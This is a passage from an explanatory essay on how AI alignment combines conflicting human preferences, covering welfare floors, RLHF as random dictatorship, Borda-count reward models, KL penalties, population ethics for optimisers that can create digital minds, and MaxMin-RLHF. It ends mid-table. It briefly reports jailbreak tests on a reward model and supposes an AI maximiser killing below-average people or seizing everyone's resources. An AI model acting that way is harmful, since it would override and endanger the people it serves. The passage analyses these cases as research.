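The best model under this floor still always gives long answers, but it mentions the grant only three quarters of the time. Ben gains 0, Ana gains 1.25 and Cleo gains 0.75, so the total drops from 2.5 to 2.

A floor works like extra weight for the people it protects. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best impact under a set of floors also maximises

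Σ (wₙ + ηₙ) × (θₙ · ψ)

where wₙ is person n's original weight, and the extra weight ηₙ is zero for anyone who is above their floor anyway. Ben's extra weight turns out to be 1, so Ben counts double. The sum for mentioning the grant is then 2 − 2 = 0. The weights alone would leave the chatbot indifferent about the grant, and the floor determines how often it appears.

The extra weight is also the total satisfaction lost per unit increase in the floor. Raising Ben's floor by 0.1 lowers the total by 0.1. This loss per unit never decreases as a floor rises.

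Requiring everyone's satisfaction to be at least zero can eliminate the entire gain. Suppose a fourth annotator, Dan, has exactly the opposite preferences to Ana. Anything that helps Ana hurts Dan, and the only model that leaves all four at zero or above is the coin toss. Restricting an AI to Pareto improvements led to the same paralysis.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe several looser constraints. A designer can let each person lose up to a set fraction of the most they could have gained, or apply the floor to the average of a group. Another version allows a personal loss if society gains enough from it:

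(1 − γ) × personal loss ≤ γ × gain in average welfare

The number γ, between 0 and 1, represents how public-spirited people are. Without a floor, Ben's loss of 0.5 comes with an average gain of 0.83, so this constraint would permit the loss if γ were at least 0.375.

### Letting a random annotator decide

Maximizing the sum gives people a reason to exaggerate. If Ben claims that mentioning the grant lowers his satisfaction by 5 instead of 2, the total for mentioning it falls to −1 and the chatbot never mentions it. Ben then gains 1.5 instead of losing 0.5.

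One remedy is to ignore how strongly people feel and have them vote on each question separately. The model never becomes less likely to give a response when more people prefer it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every rule of this kind is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. A vote on one question affects only that question, and voting for the response one likes less can never make the preferred one more likely.

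A random dictatorship is the simplest such rule. For each question, the system picks an annotator at random and gives the response that person prefers. The developer doesn't need to run the lottery, because a single model can give everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery would, exactly or as closely as the developer likes. In the example, only Cleo wants the grant mentioned, and only Cleo wants short answers.

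| Model | Mentions the grant | Gives a long answer | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | always | always | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Largest total with a floor of zero | 3/4 of the time | always | 1.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Random dictatorship | 1/3 of the time | 2/3 of the time | 0.67 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.17 |

The random dictatorship achieves only 7 per cent of the largest total. If the grant information were worth 6 to Cleo, the largest total would be 3 and the random dictatorship would do no better than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, however the designer sets each person's chance of being drawn, some set of preferences makes the random dictatorship achieve an arbitrarily small share of the largest total. This happens when a few people care a great deal and most care slightly in the opposite direction.

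Ordinary RLHF has a similar effect. Suppose a developer fits a model to pooled comparisons, and users later ask the same mix of questions. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the model gives everyone the same expected welfare as drawing an annotator at random for each question and copying that annotator's choice. If annotators always choose the response they prefer and each labels the same share of every kind of question, the procedure is exactly a random dictatorship, which is strategyproof.

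That guarantee fails when people's choices are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption in RLHF, a person chooses the first response with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much more utility it gives them than the second. Cleo would then choose the answer with the grant 99 per cent of the time, Ana 27 per cent and Ben 12 per cent, so the fitted chatbot would mention the grant in 46 per cent of its answers. Someone whose choices are noisy can always gain by pretending to be more certain. If Ben never chose the answer with the grant, for example, the chatbot would mention it in only 42 per cent of its answers.

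### Tests on four sets of human choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's weights from four sets of real choices and calculated which option each kind of model would have selected, but they did not train a language model on the results. In the kidney data, people chose between two patients described by facts such as years of waiting and expected years of life gained. In the food data, 19 people involved with the charity 412 Food Rescue chose which recipient should get a donation. The trolley problems came from the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people to choose between two groups of characters.

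| Choices | Features | New choices the linear model predicts correctly | Average majority margin | Share of the largest total lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 15 | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 7 | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 20 | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people on each side of a question, so 0.60 means an 80-20 split. The random dictatorship lost less when people agreed more. None of the losses came near the theoretical worst case, because no small group with intense preferences faced a large, mildly opposed majority. On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about which features were good and differed over how much they mattered, but on trolley problems and chatbot responses they often wanted opposite things.

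The chatbot data come from Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Developers usually generate the responses for such comparisons by sampling repeatedly from one or more models, but Zhang and colleagues found that this hides much of the disagreement between people. They surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found far more variety in the values people preferred than in the responses of 21 models. The models' English answers covered only 41 per cent of people's preference scores. For Community Alignment, they therefore asked a model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values. The range of responses matters for any welfare criterion because annotators cannot express a preference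 for a kind of answer they are never shown.

Wojtowicz and colleagues used data from the 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20 comparisons. They turned the responses into numbers with a text-embedding model and reduced these to 15 interpretable features. Welfare varied widely under the utilitarian, RLHF and strategyproof models, and all three left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have.

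The researchers then imposed three floors, each closer to zero than the last. No annotator fell below the floor, so the large losses disappeared, but average welfare dropped further each time the floor rose. A few annotators accounted for most of this drop. Removing one of them from the data lifts a constraint and makes almost everyone else better off, as removing Dan would in the example. A developer who has promised a floor but still wants a high total therefore has a reason to keep people with unusual tastes out of the annotator pool.

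The estimates of how much one annotator's presence reduces another's satisfaction are rough. When Wojtowicz and colleagues made them separately from two random halves of each annotator's comparisons, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39. The trolley results deserve even less confidence, since a model that predicts 60 per cent of choices is not much better than guessing.

The assumption of linear utility seems less of a problem. A designer can add squares or products of features as new features, and all the theorems still hold. Kidneys were the only case in which adding squares clearly improved the predictions, and even there, acting on the model without squares would have lost only about 1 per cent of total welfare.

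But the list of features is fixed in advance. If it leaves out something people care about, a floor protects only the part of their welfare that the features capture. The guarantees also become approximate if training changes how the model represents responses internally. The designer also has to know which questions users will ask. Ben's floor holds on average over an even mix of the two kinds of question, so Ben would fall below it if most users asked about paying for college.

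Comparisons are also a poor measure of how much people care. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who makes the same choice 99 times out of 100 gets larger weights than someone who wavers. The sum therefore favours decisive annotators, whether or not they have more at stake. The problem is worse when each annotator makes only one comparison. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that an indifferent population then produces the same data as one split evenly between two passionate camps.

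### What the reward model adds up

A model that copies a random annotator's choice still gives minorities some of the answers they want. In RLHF, however, the developer usually trains a reward model to score each response by how often annotators are likely to prefer it, then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough reward model, these scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating a randomly chosen alternative. The proof relies on the fact that, under the best-fitting scores, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over the alternatives, equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by Borda count. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems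 in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that developers end up with this voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

Suppose three annotators prefer response A to B and B to C, while two prefer B to C and C to A.

| Response | Share preferring it to each alternative | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 0.6 |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 0.7 |
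| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 0.2 |

B wins although most annotators think A is best. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, and mention the usual criticism that it favours bland answers. Annotators can also manipulate the result. If two of A's supporters pretend to like B least, B's count falls to 0.5 and A wins. Whoever supplies the candidates can affect the result too. Nobody prefers C to B, but without C, A would have won by three votes to two.

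The Borda count ignores how strongly people feel, so the grant information loses in Siththaranjan and colleagues' example. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons alone.

The same problem arises when annotators follow different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on a public dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgements. By estimating a range of scores for each response and using the low end, they cut the rate on the combined data to 13 per cent with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

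### How the KL penalty restrains the model

If training only maximised the score, the language model would always give the response with the highest Borda count. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 51 per cent of annotators prefer one response and 49 per cent prefer another. The trained model would give the first response every time, which is another corner solution.

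Developers hold the model back by subtracting a penalty for departing from the base model, the version they had before this stage of training. The objective becomes

average score − β × KL(π, π_base)

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives response y. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the trained model's responses, of log(π(y)/π_base(y)). The best policy is then

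π(y) ∝ π_base(y) × e^(score(y)/β)

This multiplies each response's original probability by a positive number, so anything the base model might write remains possible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the penalty prevents the model from collapsing onto a single response.

But the model can still get extremely close to a corner solution. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) calculated that when a share p of annotators prefers one of two responses, training multiplies the base model's odds of giving that response by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table assumes a base model that gives both responses equally often.

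| Annotators who prefer the first response | How often the model gives it, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 67% | 67% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

At β = 1, the model matches the random annotator. At the usual settings, it gives the answer the majority prefers nearly every time, unless opinion is almost evenly split. In the college example with β = 0.1, the chatbot would mention the grant in about one answer in a thousand and almost always give long answers. Cleo would lose 3, and the total gain would be 0.5. So standard RLHF can also end up next to a corner, but the majority's preference on each question determines which one, and it may be far from the corner with the largest total.

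Raising β to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because it also keeps the model close to the base model. Suppose the base model gives one response 999 times as often as another, and 80 per cent of annotators prefer the rarer one. After training with β = 1, the model would still give the common one 99.6 per cent of the time. Xiao and colleagues introduced the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which some people's preferences are almost completely ignored because the base model was so lopsided. Such lopsidedness seems to be common. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from two small language models, one response was usually far more probable than the other, perhaps because longer texts have lower probabilities. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses the same term for what happens with no penalty.

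Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward and argues that the penalty counteracts the loss. The formula supports the second view, since removing the penalty makes the collapse complete. But Slocum and colleagues are right that the penalty is a clumsy remedy, because β controls both its reward for variety and its reward for staying close to the base model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves useful variety if the base model is already capable, but can hold back learning if it isn't.

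Slocum and colleagues therefore weight the two parts separately. Xiao and colleagues first tried rewarding variety alone, but one of their models then produced mostly meaningless text. They fixed this by rewarding variety only among responses to which the base model gave a reasonably high probability. This change also reduced the mismatch between the language models' preferences and the reward model's by 29 per cent for one language model and 41 per cent for the other.

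Matching the annotators' split exactly is not always desirable. If 80 per cent of annotators pick the correct answer to a sum and the rest make a mistake, a chatbot that matches that split will give the wrong answer a fifth of the time. Slocum and colleagues got their best results with settings between standard RLHF and an exact match, and suggest that favouring the majority may filter out some errors. But an 80–20 split looks the same in pooled data whether the minority has misread the question or needs to hear about a grant.

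## Total and average welfare when the optimiser can create people

The radio users, patients and annotators in the earlier cases all existed before the optimisation began. Total and average welfare are interchangeable as objectives for a fixed population, but they differ once the optimiser can decide how many people there will be, and each then has its own extreme solution. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss how population size could become a choice through AI systems with experiences, desires and interests that matter for their own sake. Software is easy to copy, so anyone with enough hardware could create such minds in enormous numbers.

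### One giant recipient or countless poor ones

Total welfare can be largest when one recipient has everything. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick argued against utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a being who always gains far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Maximising the total would mean sacrificing everyone else to the monster. This is the same as the earlier division between A and B, except that A's advantage is enormous.

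Total welfare can also be highest when each person has very little. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that adding up welfare leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. For example, ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of one trillion, while 200 trillion people with a welfare of 0.01 each have a total of two trillion.

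### Sharing 1,000 units among N people

Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of resources and can create any number of people, N, who share them equally. Each person's welfare is

√(1,000/N) − 1

A share of one unit gives a welfare of exactly zero, the point at which a life stops being worth living. Total welfare is N times each person's welfare, or √(1,000N) − N. Near N = 250, one more person raises the first term by about 1 and the second by exactly 1, so the total peaks there, with everyone getting four units and having a welfare of 1. Average welfare is greatest at N = 1, where the single person has a welfare of about 30.6. Ten people would have a welfare of 9 each, for a total of 90, compared with 250 for the population of 250.

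The result depends on the 1 that the formula subtracts for the burdens of living. If the formula subtracts c instead, total welfare peaks at N = 250/c², where each person's welfare is c.

| Amount subtracted (c) | Break-even share | Number of people with the largest total | Welfare of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 25,000 | 0.1 | 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 2.5 million | 0.01 | 25,000 |

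At c = 0 there is no best population size. The total keeps growing as the AI adds people, while each person's welfare shrinks towards zero. In the earlier examples, diminishing returns could stop one person from taking everything. Here they also favour adding people, because a small amount of resources does more good for a new person than for an existing one. With constant returns (a welfare of the share minus 1), the total would be 1,000 − N, which is highest when one person gets everything.

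Reducing the resources people need to live doesn't have to make their lives worse. If every level of welfare took a hundredth of the resources, total welfare would peak at 25,000 people with a welfare of 1 each, ten times the welfare per person in the second row of the table. The Repugnant Conclusion becomes a risk when bare existence takes far fewer resources but a good life doesn't.

### Raising an average by removing people

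An average can rise without anyone becoming better off. If nine people each have a welfare of 9 and a tenth has a welfare of 1, the average is 8.2, but without the tenth person it is 9.

An AI that maximised the average welfare of the people alive at a given moment would have a reason to kill anyone below the average. Philosophers usually avoid this problem by comparing whole histories and counting everyone who ever lives, as Greaves explains in *Population axiology*. Someone who is killed then stays in the average, probably with a lower lifetime welfare. But even this version gives the AI a reason to prevent the birth of anyone whose welfare would be below average, however good that person's life would be.

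Another problem with maximising average welfare is that it can favour adding a tormented person over adding people with positive welfare, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 9. Adding 90 people with a welfare of 1 lowers the average to 1.8, while adding one person with a welfare of −20 lowers it only to 6.4.

### How digital minds could get more from resources

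Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They describe nine ways in which digital minds could qualify. The simplest is copying, since the number of minds could grow exponentially for as long as new hardware paid for itself. Digital minds may also need less energy than humans. If the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Computer clocks also already run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.

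Other routes depend on what welfare is. If it is pleasure, designers could remove the boredom and tolerance that make human pleasures fade. They might also make pleasures as intense as the worst pains. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that there was little selection pressure for such intense pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal improves that chance nearly as much. If welfare is getting what one wants, designers could create minds whose only desires are trivially satisfied, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. Superhumanly strong desires are harder to define, because defining them requires a way of comparing utilities between individuals. If welfare includes goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds could have more of those too.

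Finally, the optimiser can choose how large to make each mind. If a mind's welfare grows more slowly with size than the resources needed to build it, the largest total comes from vast numbers of tiny minds, a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. If welfare grows faster, the largest total comes from a few giant minds, which are versions of the utility monster. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient at producing welfare.

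*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* complains that the paper fails to distinguish a single mind that outweighs a human from many minds that do so together. The complaint is fair, since copying a mind doesn't make any of the copies better at using resources. But an AI that maximises total welfare would treat the two cases alike, and humans could lose their resources in either case.

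### The 99.99 per cent compromise

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. Measured by total welfare, the third is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be more than 90 per cent as good as the first, because digital minds could make the world so rich. If they made the economy a million times larger, 0.01 per cent of it would be a hundred times the size of today's economy.

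The compromise is attractive to anyone unsure which standard is right. But an AI that maximised total welfare would still reject it, because giving humans nothing scores 0.01 per cent higher. Somebody would have to impose the human share as a constraint. The loss from this floor is much smaller than the losses from the floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues tested on chatbot data.

The compromise may be harder to keep than to agree on. If digital minds had an equal claim to a basic income, their growing numbers could push the payment below what a human needs to survive, and if they had equal votes, they could change the property laws. Shulman and Bostrom argue that limits on copying need not be discriminatory if people would accept the same limits on humans in similar circumstances. For example, if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments would probably require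 parents to post a bond for each child's support. People who could duplicate themselves might likewise have to share one vote with their copies.

They also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect the arrangement. Designing someone's desires to secure their consent sounds sinister. They answer that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences anyway, and that no natural default exists. This is a reasonable point, but it would justify almost any preferences that suited the programmers.

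### Replies to the Repugnant Conclusion

Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives two of their reasons, which are that people cannot picture such large numbers and that a life barely worth living may not be much worse than an ordinary privileged one. *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a statement with 29 authors, argues that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the central goal of population ethics.

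Accepting it in a seminar is safer than building it into an optimiser. In the last row of the table, 2.5 million people each have a welfare of 0.01. If the designer has set the zero point too low by 0.02, these people's true welfare is −0.01, and the AI has created 2.5 million lives that are not worth living. Maximising total welfare pushes lives towards the zero point, where such an error matters most.

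A critical level adds a margin by counting a new life as valuable only if its welfare exceeds some positive number α. The total is then the sum of (welfare − α) over everyone. With α = 4 and the original cost of living, the AI creates ten people with a welfare of 9 each. Even if c fell to zero, each person's welfare would fall only to about 8.

But a large enough population with welfare barely above the critical level still ranks above any other. Critical levels also lead to the Sadistic Conclusion. With α = 4, adding ten people at welfare 1 counts as a loss of 30, while adding one person at welfare −20 counts as a loss of only 24. As Greaves explains, raising the critical level makes the first problem milder and the second worse.

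Maximising average welfare can work like a critical-level view when many people have already lived. Suppose a trillion people have lived, with an average welfare of 4. Adding anyone above 4 now raises the average, so the AI creates ten people instead of one. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that many criteria that are not simple sums behave like sums when a large enough population is unaffected by the choice.

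Person-affecting views reject the idea that creating happy people is a benefit. In the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, morality is "about making people happy, not making happy people". An AI with this objective would have no reason to fill the world with new minds. But the slogan is hard to make precise. Suppose the AI could create the same person with a welfare of 5 or 100. If each option is exactly as good as creating nobody, the two must be equally good, which is absurd. Counting only people who already exist is worse, because the AI would then be indifferent between giving future people blissful lives and hellish ones. A person-affecting view would also stop protecting humans if somebody else created super-beneficiaries, who would then be existing people whose interests count.

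Diminishing returns can also apply to the number of people. Variable-value theories multiply average welfare by a function of N that levels off as N grows. With N/(N + 10) as the function, the AI in the example creates eight people with a welfare of about 10.2 each. Even at c = 0 it would create only ten. But in large populations these theories behave like average welfare, so they also lead to the Sadistic Conclusion. Theodore Sider described a version that avoids this conclusion but gives the greatest weight to the best-off. If Jim has a welfare of 100 and Bob has 20, moving 40 from Jim to Bob makes the outcome worse under that version.

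*Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Parfit, 2016) defends the idea that some goods matter more than any quantity of lesser ones. On that view, no number of lives of "muzak and potatoes" could outweigh the loss of the best things in life. The problem is that, somewhere in a long series of days, each worse than the last by one pinprick, a certain number of days of one kind must be better than any number of days that are only a pinprick worse.

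### Why the search for a better theory keeps failing

Parfit hoped that somebody would find a "Theory X" without such implications, but one of his own arguments shows how hard that is. It starts with ten people at a welfare of 9 and adds ten more at 3, without making the first ten worse off. This seems no worse, since the new lives are worth living. Twenty people at 7 would be better than this mixed population, because total and average welfare are higher and everyone is equal. So twenty people at 7 are also better than ten at 9. Repeating these steps with lower numbers leads to a huge population of lives barely worth living. Anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion has to reject one of the steps, or deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next.

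*An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) proves a more general result. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) summarises it informally as showing that any complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unwelcome implications.

- The Repugnant Conclusion.
- The Sadistic Conclusion.
- An unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size with higher total and average welfare.
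- A population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier.
- Adding a group of people can be bad when adding a larger and worse-off group would be better.
- No number of excellent new lives can make up for one person's life going from barely good to slightly bad.

The proof describes a series of populations. Avoiding all the implications would require each population to be better than the next and the last to be better than the first, which no ranking can satisfy.

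Greaves points out that every such theorem assumes that the Repugnant Conclusion, or some close relative of it, is false. Accepting all these conclusions therefore avoids the contradictions, and the total satisfies all the other conditions. But some of the relatives are harder to accept. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), Arrhenius replaced the requirement to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion with a weaker and more convincing condition, and still derived a contradiction. The total also implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the better population includes people in agony. For example, ten people with a welfare of −9 plus 20,000 with a welfare of 0.01 have a total of 110, which is higher than the total of 90 for ten people with a welfare of 9. In *Cómo no evitar la conclusión muy repugnante* (2024), Rozas argues that critical levels and Parfit-style superior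 goods don't avoid this conclusion either.

### Keeping the objective uncertain

Eckersley concludes that an AI making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a complete ranking of outcomes. Training it on human feedback wouldn't solve the problem, because the people giving it hold the same conflicting principles. The AI's objective should instead remain uncertain among those principles.

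One way to do this is to leave some outcomes unranked. For example, adding a life with welfare between 0 and 4 might make a population neither better nor worse, nor leave it equally good. Eckersley proves that breaking a cycle of this kind requires leaving at least two of its comparisons open, because if only one were open, the others would together settle it.

The other way is to give each comparison a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance that A is better than B. Any consistent ranking must violate at least one comparison in the circle, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 100 per cent. In a circle of five comparisons, at least one therefore has a 20 per cent or greater chance of being violated.

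Eckersley admits that such an AI may have no clear way to decide how to act. It could do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, but none of these is ideal. Choosing freely among unranked options can even leave the AI with a plan that it ranks below its first one. Suppose it plans to create ten people, each with a welfare of 9. It may switch to a plan that adds an eleventh person at 2, because it cannot rank the two plans. It may then switch to ten people at 8.9, which it also cannot rank against the plan with eleven. It would need to remember its original plan to avoid ending up with the worse one.

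If the AI instead weights each principle's score by the probability that the principle is right and maximises the sum, it again chooses extreme populations. Greaves and Ord (2017) show in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that the total principle, or a critical-level version of it, then outweighs most rival theories when populations are large enough, even if the AI thinks it very unlikely to be right. With the figures in the last row of the table, an AI that is 99 per cent sure of the average principle and 1 per cent sure of the total creates 2.5 million people. One person scores about 32 on either principle, while 2.5 million people score 25,000 on the total, and 1 per cent of that is 250.

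This calculation assumes that one point of average welfare matters as much as one point of total welfare, though the theories provide no common scale. Multiplying the average theory's scores by 1,000 would reverse the choice. But for any fixed scale, Greaves and Ord's result holds once the possible population is large enough.

Eckersley's decision rules avoid this problem because they use only the probability that an option is best and ignore how much is at stake. The drawback is that an AI that gives 60 per cent probability to principles that slightly favour A, and 40 per cent to principles on which A is a catastrophe, would choose A. Eckersley also suggests acting only when the best option leads by a set margin, and otherwise asking a human. This would work for a hospital budget, because somebody would have time to answer.

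Eckersley also conjectures that powerful AIs with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower people unless those people threaten a wide range of objectives. The example gives some reason to doubt this, because with 2,000 units instead of 1,000 the AI could achieve both a higher total and a higher average. It could therefore have a reason to take everyone else's resources even if it were quite uncertain which of the two to maximise.

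## Training a language model for its least satisfied group

Total and average welfare can both rise while some people get nothing. Standard RLHF has a similar weakness, because it usually trains a chatbot to give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed maximin instead. Their method sorts annotators into groups, learns a reward model for each group, and trains the language model to raise whichever group's score is lowest.

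In the earlier college-admissions example, maximin would have the chatbot always give long answers and mention the Pell Grant 64 per cent of the time. Ben and Cleo would each gain 0.21 and Ana would gain 1.36, for a total of 1.79 out of a possible 2.5. That is a reasonable compromise, but maximin gives much stranger results when the groups' scores are not comparable, or when nothing the chatbot does can satisfy one of the groups.

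### What a single reward model loses

Chakraborty and colleagues begin with what they call an impossibility result. They compare how well a group does under a model trained on one pooled reward with how well it would do under a model trained for that group alone. The gap is at least

constant × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from everyone else's. With two groups, ε is just the distance between their preferences. If one group supplies 80 per cent of the feedback, this lower bound is therefore four times as large for the minority as for the majority. The constant grows as the KL penalty gets weaker.

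If two groups' ideal models differ, no single model can be ideal for both, even one trained with maximin, so "impossibility" is a strong word for this result. The theorem is useful mainly because it gives a reason to expect pooling to do the most harm to small groups with unusual preferences.

### Finding the groups and raising the lowest score

The method infers the groups from annotators' choices, so it doesn't require group labels. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that annotator's choices, refits each reward model to the annotators assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Each round of training then calculates every group's average reward under the current language model and updates the language model to raise the lowest average, with the usual KL penalty. The group being targeted can therefore change from one round to the next.

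In the first experiment, a small model, GPT-2, wrote film reviews. A simulated majority of 80 per cent preferred positive reviews and the other 20 per cent preferred short ones. With a single reward model, GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews that were too long for the minority. With maximin, its reviews were both positive and short. This was an easy test because the two groups' preferences were compatible.

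The second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators and judging the results. The table covers one of three pairs of groups. The win rate is how often GPT-4, applying a group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Training | Reward model's accuracy, majority | Reward model's accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
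|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups equal | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Maximin | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

At a majority-to-minority ratio of 10 to 1, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss. Maximin gave the minority a much higher win rate without hurting the majority. But the maximin run seems to have used groups of equal size, so the fairest comparison is with the first row. Maximin beat that row's baseline for every group in all three pairs, by between 0.8 and 8 percentage points. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about seven points, so the evidence for any one pair is weak.

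### Successors and very small groups

A group's own reward model needs data from that group, so maximin training can fail the minorities that most need it. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that the minority in the film-review task had to supply about 20 per cent of the feedback before it did roughly as well as the majority. The error bound for a group's reward model is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data from that group. A 1 per cent minority supplies only 100 of 10,000 comparisons, so its bound is about ten times as wide as one based on all of them.

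Their remedy is to learn a shared set of features from everyone's feedback, then learn only the weights on those features separately for each group. In a version of the film-review task where both groups liked short reviews, this raised a 1 per cent minority's score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for training on the true rewards. On school mathematics problems, where the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted patient, Socratic ones, it raised a 5 per cent minority's score from 0.14 to 0.29. But the original method did better once the minority reached 15 per cent. Sharing features probably helps a group with little data but hinders one that has enough.

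In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) avoid separate reward models by building on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons themselves. They give more weight to groups whose choices the model has predicted badly so far. The model also learns which group each prompt comes from, so it can answer different groups differently. On survey data from several countries, this improved results for the worst-served groups. They concede that the objective may be "overly conservative" and lower average performance, and they also explore a mixture of the average and the worst case.

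In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) minimise the largest regret of any group instead. A group's regret is the reward it would get from a model trained for it alone, minus the reward it gets from the shared model. They used opinion-poll data to simulate users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Under their method, Mexico's regret was 1.73 and the other three countries had none. The largest regret was 3.18 under ordinary DPO and 3.54 when the system picked at random among the specialised models. With three invented personality types, their method reduced the largest regret by less, from 4.14 under ordinary DPO to 3.44.

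They also offer a remedy for the earlier problem that one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish two opposed camps from an indifferent population. Asking each user to pick the best of three responses can reveal the groups under fairly mild conditions.

More recent work also focuses on regret. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to the later stages of training, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses it to guard against errors in a reward model rather than conflicts between groups. In *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude that such methods reduce domination by one group, but that their behaviour depends strongly on the welfare function the designer chooses.

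### Subtracting a constant changes the winner

Maximin compares one group's level of reward with another's, but the feedback contains no information about levels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator's choice depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards. If the developer subtracts 4 from every reward in one group's model, the predicted choices stay the same.

The subtraction can still change which chatbot maximin selects. Suppose a developer has trained three versions and will release one of them.

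| Version | Experts' reward | Novices' reward | Lower of the two | Lower after subtracting 4 from experts | Lower after subtracting 4 from novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 9 | 3 | 3 | **3** | −1 |
| Medium answers | 6 | 5 | **5** | 2 | 1 |
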